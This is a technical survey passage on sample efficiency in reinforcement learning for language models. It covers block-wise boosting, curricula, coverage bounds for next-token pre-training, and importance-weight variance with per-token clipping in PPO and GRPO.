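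3. For each selected block, sample roughly $C_{\text{seq}}(B)$ responses from the reference policy, up to a logarithm. Keep those that reach the correct end state and have probability at least $1/C_{\text{seq}}(B)$ under the reference policy. Then fit a rule whose own list of states is among the kept responses for as many blocks as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a number of times proportional to $\log(H/B)$, and combine the resulting block models by vote.
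5. Compose the result with itself: run it on the first block, give its end state to the second block as a starting state, and so on. This produces a full-length model that is right at least three quarters of the time.
6. Train further full-length models in the same way, concentrating on whole problems where the vote is in doubt, and let them vote as well. About $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ of them bring the final error down to $\varepsilon$.

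The probability threshold in step 3 removes many responses that are right by accident. In the modulo-2 example, every list with a mistake is less likely than the correct list, so only the correct one passes.

Rajaraman and colleagues call this outcome "coverage expansion". At the start, the reference policy might solve a full-length problem once in a million attempts. After step 5, the learner has a model that usually solves such a problem, and it can improve that model as if coverage had been good at full length from the beginning.

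### Why block errors must be small

An incorrect end state gives the next block the wrong starting point, and later blocks are unlikely to repair the damage. The composed model can fail only if the block model makes a mistake on some block that began from the correct state. The probability of such a failure is at most the sum of the error rates over the blocks:

$$\Pr(\text{composed model is wrong})\le\frac{H}{B}\times(\text{average block error}).$$

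The inequality holds even if the errors are dependent. To keep the total from exceeding one quarter, the average block error must be at most $B/(4H)$, which is 2.5% for 10 blocks and 0.025% for 1,000.

Training a single block model to that accuracy would cancel much of the benefit of splitting. The number of examples grows in proportion to one over the error, so 1,000 blocks would require 100 times as many examples as 10 blocks, each with its own batch of reference samples. Voting needs much less data. If each model is right three quarters of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 13 models is wrong about 2.4% of the time, which is accurate enough for 10 blocks. About 40 models are enough for 1,000 blocks.

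*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) relies on the same arithmetic without any training. It splits a 20-disk puzzle into more than a million single steps and takes at least three language-model samples for each. Voting on every step produced a complete solution without a mistake. If each step had an independent error rate of one in 100,000, a full run without voting would succeed less than once in 30,000 attempts.

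Separately trained models often fail on the same blocks, however, and voting helps little when they do. Boosting, a classical method for combining weak predictors, addresses this by choosing what each new model trains on. AutoLearn.RL weights a block by how much one more correct vote would reduce the chance of a wrong final vote, assuming that later models are each right three quarters of the time. In a vote among three models, for example, the third trains only on blocks where exactly one of the first two was right, because the first two votes already settle the result on all other blocks.

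AutoLearn.RL tests all the blocks in a long problem for usefulness, then picks at random among those that pass. Rajaraman and colleagues call this step inverted sampling. If the learner instead picked one block at random from each problem and then tested it, it would discard most problems when few blocks still need attention.

This changes the distribution of training blocks, which introduces another density ratio, between the blocks boosting requires and the blocks the learner gets. Suppose there are 101 equally likely problems, each with 100 blocks. One problem is hard in every block, and the other 100 are each hard in a single block. Half of all hard blocks belong to the first problem, but inverted sampling selects from it only once in 101 draws, so the ratio for its blocks is about 50. To control the ratio, the proof sets aside a small set of problems and counts them as failures. In this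 example, setting aside the first problem lowers accuracy by less than 1%. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the ratio on the remaining problems grows only logarithmically with the number of blocks, apart from a factor that depends on how much they set aside.

### The one-time cost and the cost of accuracy

Theorem 4.2 of the paper bounds the cost of reaching error $\varepsilon$. Let $d$ be the Natarajan dimension of the class of rules, a measure of its complexity that is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. Up to logarithms, the algorithm needs $d/\varepsilon$ full-length problems, and

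$$\text{verifier calls}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac d\varepsilon\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac HB\,d\,C_{\text{ans}}(B)+d\,C_{\text{seq}}(B)\right),$$

$$\text{states generated}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{dH}{\varepsilon}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(dH\,C_{\text{ans}}(B)+dB\,C_{\text{seq}}(B)\right).$$

In each line, the first term is the work needed to reach the desired accuracy, which consists of running the current models on full-length problems and checking their answers. It does not depend on the reference policy's coverage. The second term is work done only once, and it depends on coverage but hardly at all on $\varepsilon$. In this term, $C_{\text{ans}}$ multiplies the full length because guess-and-check labels every block of a problem, while $C_{\text{seq}}$ multiplies only the block length because training uses at most one block from each problem.

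Part I of the series, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses boosting without blocks. Its baseline samples full-length responses for every prompt, keeps the correct ones and trains on them, which requires about $d\,C_{\text{seq}}(H)/\varepsilon$ responses. Boosting over prompts reduces the number to about $d\,C_{\text{seq}}(H)+d/\varepsilon$, because each model in the vote needs only moderate accuracy and therefore only about $d$ prompts. The full-length coverage term $C_{\text{seq}}(H)$ is no longer multiplied by $1/\varepsilon$, but the number of responses still grows in proportion to it.

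The table compares the number of verifier calls, in multiples of $d$, for 10 blocks with both block coefficients equal to 4. It assumes that full-length coverage is as bad as the bound allows, and it leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Final error | Filtering full responses | Boosting over prompts (Part I) | Blocks and boosting (Part II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 1 million | 54 |
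| 1% | 100 million | 1 million | 144 |
| 0.1% | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,044 |

The omitted factors are large. In the proof, the one-time work for the block method includes the seventh power of the number of block models in a vote. With 10 blocks and 13 models, that factor is about 63 million, so the proved bound is no better than sampling full responses. But the work of sampling full responses grows exponentially with the number of blocks and soon exceeds the bound. With 30 blocks, a vote among 21 models might be enough, and the seventh power of 21 is about 2 billion, while $4^{30}$ is about $10^{18}$. The proof gives only an upper bound for the block method, and a practical version could need far less work.

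Part II also considers a learner that can ask a teacher for the correct state at any step, with each state counting as one label. Methods that ask for every state of each training example need a number of labels proportional to $dH$ in the worst case. Splitting once and boosting reduces this to about $d\sqrt H$. The full algorithm, AutoLearn, keeps splitting the blocks until each is a single step, and the number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any power of $H$. For $H=65{,}536$, it would split each block into 16 parts, over four rounds. In reinforcement learning, guess-and-check replaces this teacher.

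### When a problem splits into blocks

These guarantees need a verifier that can check intermediate states. If a program checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the learner again needs ten correct blocks in a row. The checks must also be accurate. With a block coefficient of 4, a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong end states would mislabel about 3% of blocks, and about a quarter of ten-block problems would contain at least one wrong label. Rajaraman and colleagues list imperfect verifiers as an open problem in Part I.

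If the verifier can check any step, as the theorem assumes, single-step blocks may take less computation. Suppose every step is equally reliable and a ten-step block has a coefficient of 4, so that each step is correct with probability 0.87. For 100 steps, checking every step takes about 115 verifier calls and generates 115 states. Checking every tenth step takes about 40 calls and generates 400 states. Longer blocks are therefore useful when checks take a lot of computation or are possible only at certain points, such as the end of a lemma or a function in a program.

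If every step uses the same rule, the learner can treat a block from the middle of a problem as a separate problem and use one block model everywhere. Adding the step number to the state would let the rule change over time. But if the rules at different times have nothing in common, the learner has to learn each one separately, and $d$ grows with length.

The requirement that the next state depend only on the current state and input is harder to meet in language models. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a state can be a group of tokens, which would cover models with a fixed attention window. Their theorem does not cover a transformer that attends to the whole text, even if the task has a short state. Treating the whole prefix as the state would meet the requirement but remove most of the advantage. A correct end state would then mean that all the text so far is correct, so $C_{\text{ans}}$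 would equal $C_{\text{seq}}$. The reference policy would also need good coverage of the next block after every possible prefix.

Finally, the rule must be deterministic. For random transitions, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of a composed model is at most the number of blocks times the average divergence on one block, so composition still works. But the learner can no longer tell whether it has solved a block by checking one end state, because several end states may be possible and the model must match their probabilities. Part I does not require states to be short, but its reinforcement learning result also assumes deterministic models.

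### Curricula that lengthen the problem

A curriculum can also reduce the cost of coverage by moving through a series of intermediate policies. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, consider policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_L$, where each solves a slightly harder task than the one before and $\pi_L$ solves the full task. With $\pi_0$ as the reference policy,

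$$\frac{\pi_L(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\pi_\ell(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\ell-1}(y\mid x)}.$$

The ratios between stages multiply to give the full density ratio, but if a learner trains on one stage at a time, the numbers of samples it needs for each stage only add. With six stages and a ratio of 10 at each, getting one success at every stage takes about 60 draws, compared with a million for a direct attempt. If the number of samples needed for learning is proportional to the square of the ratio, the comparison becomes 600 to $10^{12}$.

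Bu and colleagues prove an exponential gain of this kind for a model of reasoning in which the base policy chooses uniformly among the allowed next steps. They study two curricula. One starts with short versions of the task and adds steps. The other starts by giving most of a correct solution as a hint and removes more of it at each stage. Besides a score for the full task, the first curriculum needs rewards for the shorter versions, and the second needs correct partial solutions. The unknown-string problem provides neither, so neither curriculum can be used there.

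Developers can also start with short problems and join them into long ones. *h1* (2025) chains school-level mathematics problems so that later parts depend on earlier answers, and lengthens the chains during training. The reward depends only on the final answer. This training raised accuracy on harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics, by a factor of up to 2.06. Competition problems are not chains of school exercises, so the gain suggests that some of what a model learns from artificial chains carries over to problems without known block boundaries.

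## Pre-training by next-token prediction and coverage of long sequences

Every method so far takes the base model's coverage as given, and that coverage comes largely from pre-training. Chen and colleagues show in *The Coverage Principle* that a trained model's coverage is often not much worse for long sequences than for short ones, even though small errors in next-token prediction multiply over a sequence. They also identify conditions under which it is much worse.

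They treat the training text as $n$ pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, drawn from a data distribution $\pi_D$. Training selects the model from a class $\Pi$ that gives these responses the highest total log probability:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\pi(y^i\mid x^i).$$

This is maximum likelihood, which by the chain rule is next-token prediction. The target policy is now $\pi_D$, so the coverage profile $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of responses drawn from $\pi_D$ that are at least $N$ times less likely under the trained model than under $\pi_D$.

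### The pessimistic estimate

Developers usually track pre-training by its cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability of the next token. The amount by which this loss exceeds its lowest possible value is a KL divergence per token, and over a sequence these divergences add. By the earlier bound, $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\mathrm{KL}/(\log N-1)$, a sampling budget of

$$N\approx e^{1+\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$$

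is enough to bring the profile down to $\varepsilon$. If the divergence is 0.001 per token and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, this is about 60,000 samples for 1,000 tokens and $7\times10^{43}$ for 10,000 tokens.

More careful training cannot always stop the KL divergence from growing with length. Chen and colleagues give a class of models with a single parameter for which any learner that returns a model from the class can have

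$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)\ge\frac{H}{4n}$$

with probability at least 1/4. In their example, nearly all prompts call for fair coin flips, which every model in the class predicts perfectly. A fraction $1/(2n)$ of prompts call for flips of a biased coin that lands on one side 88% of the time, and the parameter determines which side. At least half the time, the training data contain no prompt of the rare kind, so the learner has to guess the bias. If it hedges by predicting a fair coin, it pays a divergence of about 0.33 for every token of a rare response. (Averaged over all prompts, this gives a constant nearer 1/6 than 1/4, but the growth with $H$ is the same.)

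With 1,000 examples and responses of 10,000 tokens, the hedging learner's KL divergence is about 1.6. By the formula above, bringing the coverage profile down to 1% would take about $10^{72}$ samples. But the profile is at most 0.05% for every $N$ above 1, at any length, because the model is exactly right on every common prompt and the rare prompts make up only 0.05% of the total. KL divergence multiplies the frequency of a failure by its log ratio, which can be proportional to $H$, while the coverage profile counts only the frequency.

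An even simpler example can make the KL divergence infinite. Suppose the response is a single bit that equals 1 with probability $p^*=0.001$, and the learner sees 1,000 examples. Maximum likelihood sets the model's probability of a 1 to its observed frequency. There is a 37% chance that the data contain no 1, and the model then assigns probability zero to a response of 1. This makes the density ratio for that response and the KL divergence infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001 at every $N\ge2$.

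More data improve coverage, but the expected KL divergence stays infinite because the chance of seeing no 1 never reaches zero. If $n$ is much larger than $1/p^*$, the observed frequency is very likely to be at least half of $p^*$, and the model covers both responses to within a factor of 2. If $n$ is smaller, $p^*$ is at most of order $1/n$, so missing that response entirely adds at most that much to the coverage profile. In both cases, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the profile is at most of order $\log(1/\delta)/n$.

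Chen and colleagues call the probability of such unseen cases "missing mass". *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) measures a similar quantity in language models that generate graphs. It was between 0.132 and 0.220 for the rarest patterns and at most 0.008 for the more common ones.

### A bound without the length factor

The main theorem extends this to general model classes. It measures the size of a class by its covering number $\mathcal N(\alpha)$, the smallest number of models such that every model in the class agrees with one of them to within a factor of $e^\alpha$ on the probability of every response. Theorem 4.1 assumes realizability, meaning that $\pi_D$ belongs to the class. For $N\ge8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

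$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{\frac{\log\mathcal N(\alpha)}{n}+\alpha\right\}\;+\;\frac{\log\mathcal N(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lesssim$ hides another.

The first term, which Chen and colleagues call fine-grained, depends on how many models the learner must tell apart at high precision. It is the usual error rate for estimating a distribution, divided by $\log N$, so coverage improves as the sampling budget $N$ grows. The second, coarse-grained term accounts for missing mass. It treats two models as the same if their probabilities differ by less than a factor of $N^c$, so it depends less on the size of the class as $N$ grows. However, it is not divided by $\log N$. For a finite class, both terms are at most of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, regardless of sequence length.

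Older analyses give weaker bounds. A bound based on KL divergence has an extra factor equal to the logarithm of the largest possible density ratio. This factor can be proportional to $H$. A bound based on the Hellinger distance, a measure of difference between distributions that stays finite when KL does not, avoids this factor but does not improve as $N$ grows.

The coverage bound can still depend on response length through the covering number. Chen and colleagues study autoregressive linear models, in which the next token's probability is proportional to $e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y_{1:h})\rangle}$ for fixed features $\phi$ with norm at most $B$ and a weight vector $\theta$ with norm at most 1. With $d$ features, their bound on coverage contains $H$ only inside logarithms. Making responses 1,000 times longer adds about 7 to each logarithm, whereas the KL divergence can grow a thousandfold.

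Both terms of the theorem are necessary for maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues show this for the coarse term with an example that has one common response and $d-1$ rare ones, each with probability about $1/(4n)$. At least half of the rare responses are likely to be absent from the data, and training lowers their probabilities as far as the class allows. The model then fails to cover responses with total probability of order $d/n$, and increasing $N$ does not help unless $N$ is enormous.

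### Why likelihood penalizes poor coverage

Suppose a candidate model has $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}=1\%$ and there are 100,000 training examples. On about 1,000 of these examples, the candidate assigns the response at most a thousandth of its true probability. Each of these examples lowers the candidate's log likelihood by at least $\log1000\approx6.9$ relative to that of the true distribution. Together they lower it by at least about 6,900.

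Maximum likelihood selects this candidate only if its gains on the other examples make up for the loss. A wrong model can fit a sample better than the true distribution only by chance, and large gains are exponentially unlikely. With high probability, no model in a finite class gains more than about $2\log|\Pi|$, plus $\log4$ for each badly covered example. For a class of $2^{1000}$ models, this total is about 2,800, far less than the 6,900 the candidate must make up. The candidate therefore has a lower likelihood than the true distribution, which is also in the class.

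In general, a model can achieve the highest likelihood only if its losses, at least of order $n\,\mathrm{Cov}_N\log N$, are no larger than the possible gains from chance, of order $\log|\Pi|$. Solving for $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ gives the fine-grained term. The coarse-grained term covers the chance that the sample contains unusually few of the badly covered responses. The argument doesn't depend on length because it requires only a lower limit on the loss from each badly covered response. A bound on KL divergence also requires an upper limit, and the log ratio of a 10,000-token response can be enormous.

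### Inherent variance as an effective length

A large network has so many features that a bound proportional to $d$ is of little use. If $d$ is unlimited and only the lengths of the features and weights are bounded, the covering number can grow polynomially with $H$. Chen and colleagues replace it with a quantity that depends on the data, the inherent variance:

$$\sigma_\star^2=\mathbb E_{\pi_D}\left[\sum_{h=1}^H\big\|\phi(x,y_{1:h})-\mathbb E[\phi(x,y_{1:h})\mid x,y_{<h}]\big\|^2\right].$$

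Each term measures how much the features vary with the choice of the next token. A token that the prefix nearly determines adds almost nothing, so $\sigma_\star^2$ acts as an effective length that counts mainly the tokens where the text could go several ways. These are often called pivotal tokens. For autoregressive linear models under realizability, Theorem 4.2 gives

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi)]\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\star^2}{n\log N}}+\frac{B^2}{n}.$$

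Suppose features have length at most 5. An even choice between two tokens whose features are 2 apart adds 1 to the inherent variance. A choice with odds of about 22,000 to 1 adds only 0.0045, even if the two tokens' features are 10 apart. A response with 200 even choices and 9,800 nearly certain tokens has an inherent variance of about 244, compared with 10,000 if every token were an even choice.

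| 10,000-token responses | $\sigma_\star^2$ | Examples for $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}=1\%$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 200 even choices, the rest nearly certain | 244 | 350,000 |
| Every token an even choice | 10,000 | 14.5 million |

If the number of even choices grows in proportion to length, so does the number of examples needed. Chen and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. When $\sigma_\star^2$ is of order $H$ and $d$ is unlimited, maximum likelihood needs at least on the order of $H$ examples for any useful coverage. The number of examples needed is still polynomial in length, whereas the estimate from KL divergence was exponential.

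Large language models seem to make most of their errors at uncertain tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares the predictions of models of up to 12 billion parameters with the frequencies of next tokens in their training corpus. For prefixes that occur often, the 12-billion-parameter model's error had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the entropy of the corpus frequencies, which measures how uncertain the next token is. Among the frequent prefixes with high entropy, longer ones had smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.70. These results support giving more weight to uncertain tokens, but the paper measures errors at single tokens, which need not compound over a whole response as the theorem describes.

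### Stochastic gradient descent and gradient normalization

These theorems assume that training finds the exact maximum of the likelihood. In practice, developers use variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the probability of the latest examples. Large training runs often pass over the corpus only once. Chen and colleagues analyze this case for autoregressive linear models, with one response per step, and find that the dependence on length returns. For any constant step size there is a data distribution with $\sigma_\star\le1$ on which, with probability at least 1/2,

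$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\;\ge\;c\cdot\min\left\{\frac{H}{T\log N},\,1\right\}$$

throughout $T$ steps. Doubling the length can then double the number of examples that SGD needs, even though nearly every token is predictable.

Different prompts need different step sizes. The gradient for a response is a sum of $H$ token gradients, and on some prompts these all point in the same direction. A step size much above $1/(HB)$ then overshoots, and in one construction the parameters jump back and forth between two wrong values. On other prompts the gradient is small, so training with a step size of $1/(HB)$ takes on the order of $H$ steps to make enough progress.

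Normalizing the gradient solves this. The learner averages the gradient over a batch of $K$ responses to get $\hat g$, and then updates

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{\hat g}{\lambda+\|\hat g\|},$$

followed by a projection if $\theta$ has left the allowed set. No step is longer than $\eta$, even if the responses are very long. With suitable choices of $\eta$ and $\lambda$, the coverage profile averaged over $T$ steps is at most of order

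$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\star^2}{T\log N}}+\frac{B^2}{T}+\frac{B}{K\log N}.$$

The last term is the bias that normalization introduces, and larger batches reduce it. The guarantee does not depend explicitly on $H$, but the number of examples needed to reach a target accuracy of $\varepsilon$ can grow like $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for exact maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues speculate, but do not prove, that Adam, which is used to train many language models, has a similar advantage because it rescales the gradient separately for each parameter.

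The learner can also remove the length factor if the training text comes from a teacher model whose token probabilities are known. It adds up the KL divergence between teacher and student along each response and ignores the remaining tokens once the total passes $\log N$. The resulting rate matches that of exact maximum likelihood.

A third method updates the parameters after every token, during both training and generation, and restores them before the next prompt. Its bound on the KL divergence does not depend on sequence length. The lower bound of $H/(4n)$ does not apply because updating the parameters during generation takes the model outside the original class.

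### Experiments on paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. Each prompt lists a graph's edges, a start node and a target node, and the response is a path from the start to the target. Every intermediate layer has four nodes, only some of which lead onwards.

Chen and colleagues varied the length by using graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of prompts, only one path works. In another 5%, half the layers have two usable nodes, and the correct choice follows a rule too difficult for the model to learn from the data. In the last 1%, the path in the data is chosen at random from 16 valid paths. After training, the KL divergence was roughly proportional to the number of layers, but $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ did not depend on it.

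This can happen, for example, when a model guesses on the difficult prompts. It makes 4, 8 or 12 two-way choices, depending on length, so the density ratio of the correct path is 16, 256 or 4,096. The log ratio grows in proportion to length, but the same 5% of prompts count as failures under $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ each time. The experiment illustrates the theory's mechanism well, but it keeps the share of difficult prompts the same at every length. In real text, longer documents may contain more that a model cannot learn, which could make coverage worse.

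A separate experiment compared KL divergence and coverage as predictors of Pass@N, the probability that at least one of $N$ samples is correct. The model had to follow one rule on 90% of prompts and the opposite rule on the other 10%, but the feature that distinguished the two kinds of prompt was too difficult to learn. KL divergence kept falling during training, but coverage improved at first and then worsened as the model moved probability towards the more common rule.

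The arithmetic is simple if the model divides all its probability between the two rules' paths in the same way on every prompt:

| | 90% on the common rule | 50% on each rule |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_4$ | 10% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 82% | 50% |
| Pass@4 | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Pass@8 | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| Pass@12 | 97.2% | 99.98% |

The model with the lower KL divergence does better with a single sample, but the other does better with four or more. This agrees with the measurements at 4, 8 and 12 samples, where KL divergence and coverage predicted Pass@N about equally well for small $N$ and coverage predicted it better for large $N$.

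A developer who plans to draw many samples may therefore want to choose a checkpoint by coverage. The true density ratios are unknown, so Chen and colleagues compare checkpoints with each other. For each candidate, they find the other checkpoint that most often assigns held-out responses at least $N$ times the probability that the candidate does, and they select the candidate for which this share of responses is smallest. In the experiment, this tournament selected checkpoints with better Pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence. Its guarantee also does not require realizability. Without realizability, maximum likelihood can select a model that fits most prompts exactly but fails on a few, even when the class contains another model that is slightly wrong on most prompts but covers them all.

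### From covering the data to solving a task

Good coverage of the data distribution helps with a task only if the data contain good responses to it. If a target policy's density ratio to the data distribution is at most $M$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{MN}(\text{target}\,\|\,\hat\pi)\;\le\;M\cdot\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

Suppose 10% of the data's responses to each prompt are correct, and the target is the data distribution restricted to those, so $M=10$. If $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ for the data is 0.1%, then $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ for the target is at most 1%. But if only one response in a million is correct, the same 1% bound requires the model to fail to cover at most one in 100 million of the data's responses. In the unknown-string problem, a model trained on uniformly random strings would learn to generate each bit uniformly at random. That model covers its data perfectly, but finding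 $s$ still takes $2^H$ draws on average.

For reasoning tasks, this condition can be stricter than necessary because it concerns whole responses. Chen and colleagues also define an answer-level profile that uses only the probability of the final answer, as $C_{\text{ans}}$ does for blocks. This profile is never larger than the one for whole responses, and it is sufficient for best-of-N when only the answer matters.

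Even word counts can show how well a corpus matches a task. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares three versions of a 3.36-billion-parameter model, each trained on 60 billion tokens from a different corpus. On all eight benchmarks, accuracy was higher when the corpus's word frequencies were closer to the benchmark's. Because the comparison covers only three corpora, other differences in their quality could explain part of this result.

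Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, provide more direct evidence by changing the training data while keeping the training objective the same. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct for five solutions to each coding problem in sequence, each time showing it the earlier solutions and asking for a different one. They then fine-tuned the model to give each solution in response to the problem alone, without checking whether the solutions worked. A control used five independently generated solutions.

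| Change in percentage points | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@100, varied solutions | +10.8 | +12.5 | +12.4 |
| Pass@100, independent solutions | +0.7 | +1.8 | −3.4 |
| Pass@1, varied solutions | −2.2 | −1.7 | −6.4 |

When Fithian and colleagues trained on half the problems in each benchmark, Pass@100 on the other half also rose, by 7 to 17 points. They use "coverage" to mean Pass@k. Their experiment does not test the theorems' claims about length, because they do not vary response length. It does show that next-token training can teach a model the variety in its data, though with some drop in the success rate of a single attempt.

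## Importance weights when training on responses from an older policy

Reinforcement learning also uses a density ratio between the policy being updated, $\pi$, and the policy that generated the training responses, $\mu$. This ratio doesn't involve the optimal policy or the reference policy. In most systems $\mu$ is an earlier copy of $\pi$, so the per-token ratios are close to 1 even when $\pi$ is still far from the optimal policy. But the ratio for a whole response is the product of the per-token ratios, so small deviations from 1 can still compound.

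The ratio enters through the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the expected reward fastest. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the gradient on responses from $\mu$ is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\rho_h,\qquad \rho_h=\frac{\pi(y_h\mid y_{<h})}{\mu(y_h\mid y_{<h})}.$$

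The advantage $A(y)$ is the response's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The importance weight $w(y)$ makes a response count more if the current policy $\pi$ is more likely to produce it than $\mu$ was. If $\pi$ and $\mu$ are identical, every weight is 1.

### How the two policies drift apart

Generating responses in large batches uses hardware efficiently, so developers usually generate one large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the policy after each. The policy that generated the batch is therefore current only for the first update. With 64 mini-batches, the last update uses responses from a policy that is 63 updates old. Asynchronous systems, which keep generating text while training runs, add further delay. Researchers call this gap between the generating policy and the current policy "policy staleness".

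The two policies can differ even when their parameters are the same. Training systems generate text with inference software, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate software, such as Megatron. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the two programs add numbers in different orders and at different precisions. The resulting differences in rounding give the same token slightly different probabilities in each program.

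Mixture-of-experts models make these differences larger. Their router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. When two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can switch the choice and abruptly change a token's probability. A drop from 0.9 to 0.001 gives a per-token ratio of about 0.001, and the opposite change gives 900. Training also changes the routes. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that after a single update, roughly 10% of the experts a 48-layer Qwen3 model used for the same response were different.

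### The variance of a product of weights

Whole-response weights make the gradient correct on average, but a learner has only a finite batch. How far its estimate strays depends on the second moment of the weights, which equals the average ratio $C_{\text{avg}}$ from earlier with $\mu$ in place of the reference policy. For one token it is $1+\chi_h^2$, where $\chi_h^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two next-token distributions. If the ratios at different positions are independent, their second moments multiply. The mean weight is exactly 1, so

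$$\mathrm{Var}_\mu(w)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}(1+\chi_h^2)-1.$$

Suppose each per-token ratio is independently 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Its mean is 1 and its second moment is $(1.5^2+0.5^2)/2=1.25$. A response's weight is the product of these ratios, so after 50 tokens its second moment is $1.25^{50}$, or about 70,000. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 70,000 old responses are then equivalent to about one fresh response. The median weight is only 0.0008. About 3% of responses have a weight above 1, and they carry 97% of the total weight, so a few responses determine the direction of the update.

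With per-token ratios of 1.01 and 0.99, the second moment of the weight is 2.7 after 10,000 tokens and 22,000 after 100,000. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the log weights in a real training run with about 217,000 responses of up to 18,000 tokens. The standard deviation was about $0.03\sqrt H$ for responses of $H$ tokens. At 10,000 tokens this is 3, so a response one standard deviation above the average log weight counts about 20 times as much as one at the average.

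### Per-token weights and the bias they accept

PPO and GRPO, the standard policy-gradient methods mentioned earlier, avoid the product by giving each token only its own ratio:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[A(y)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\rho_h\,\nabla\log\pi(y_h\mid y_{<h})\right].$$

PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, while GRPO gives all tokens the advantage of the whole response. Both methods clip the ratios, so once an update has raised the probability of a token in a good response by, say, 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the objective.

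The ratio $\rho_h$ corrects for how often each policy chooses the token after a given prefix, but not for how often each policy reaches that prefix. With two tokens, the full correction is

$$\rho_1\rho_2-1=(\rho_1-1)+(\rho_2-1)+(\rho_1-1)(\rho_2-1),$$

and the per-token objective drops the last term. A response of $H$ tokens has $H(H-1)/2$ such pairs, which is why the error can grow quadratically with length. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the per-token objective as a first-order approximation that is likely to hold only if staleness and software differences are both small.

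Suppose an update makes every token of a correct response 0.1% more likely. A 100-token response becomes 1.105 times as likely, and the first-order estimate is 1.1. At 1,000 tokens the true factor is 2.7 and the estimate is 2. At 10,000 tokens the true factor is about 22,000 and the estimate is 11.

Li and colleagues bound the difference between the actual change in expected reward and the change that the per-token objective predicts. Let $\delta$ be the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies' next-token distributions after any prefix, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The classical argument multiplies the change in the policy's choice at position $h$, of order $\sqrt\delta$, by the change in the distribution of prefixes before it, of order $h\sqrt\delta$. Summing over all $H$ positions gives a bound of order $H^2\delta$. Li and colleagues tighten this to $H^{3/2}\delta$.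 KL divergence adds over tokens, but the distance between the two prefix distributions grows only as its square root, so the change in the prefixes is of order $\sqrt{h\delta}$. They also give a bound that uses the KL divergence $D$ of the whole response.

| Bound on the error | At $H=4{,}096$, $\delta=10^{-4}$, $D=0.01$ |
|---|---|
| $H(H-1)\,\delta$ | 1,677 |
| $\tfrac43H^{3/2}\,\delta$ | 35 |
| $2H\sqrt{\delta D}$ | 8.2 |

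The last bound is linear in $H$ only if $D$ does not grow with length. If every token contributes equally to $D$, then $D$ is proportional to $H$ and the bound again grows like $H^{3/2}$. None of the three bounds guarantees any improvement in this example, because the reward can't change by more than 1. The $H^{3/2}$ bound falls below 1 only when $\delta$ is less than about $3\times10^{-6}$. These are worst-case limits, so the real error may be far smaller.

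The argument for per-token weights is that training can stay in the range where the approximation is accurate. The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* presents the objective as a local approximation that gradually becomes less accurate as the policies diverge, and clipping or a KL penalty keeps them close. Its gradient is exact when $\pi = \mu$. Li and Liu (2025) agree that the bias is tolerable when it comes only from parameter updates, since clipping can limit those. They consider it intolerable when expert routing and software differences add a large mismatch that the algorithm doesn't control.

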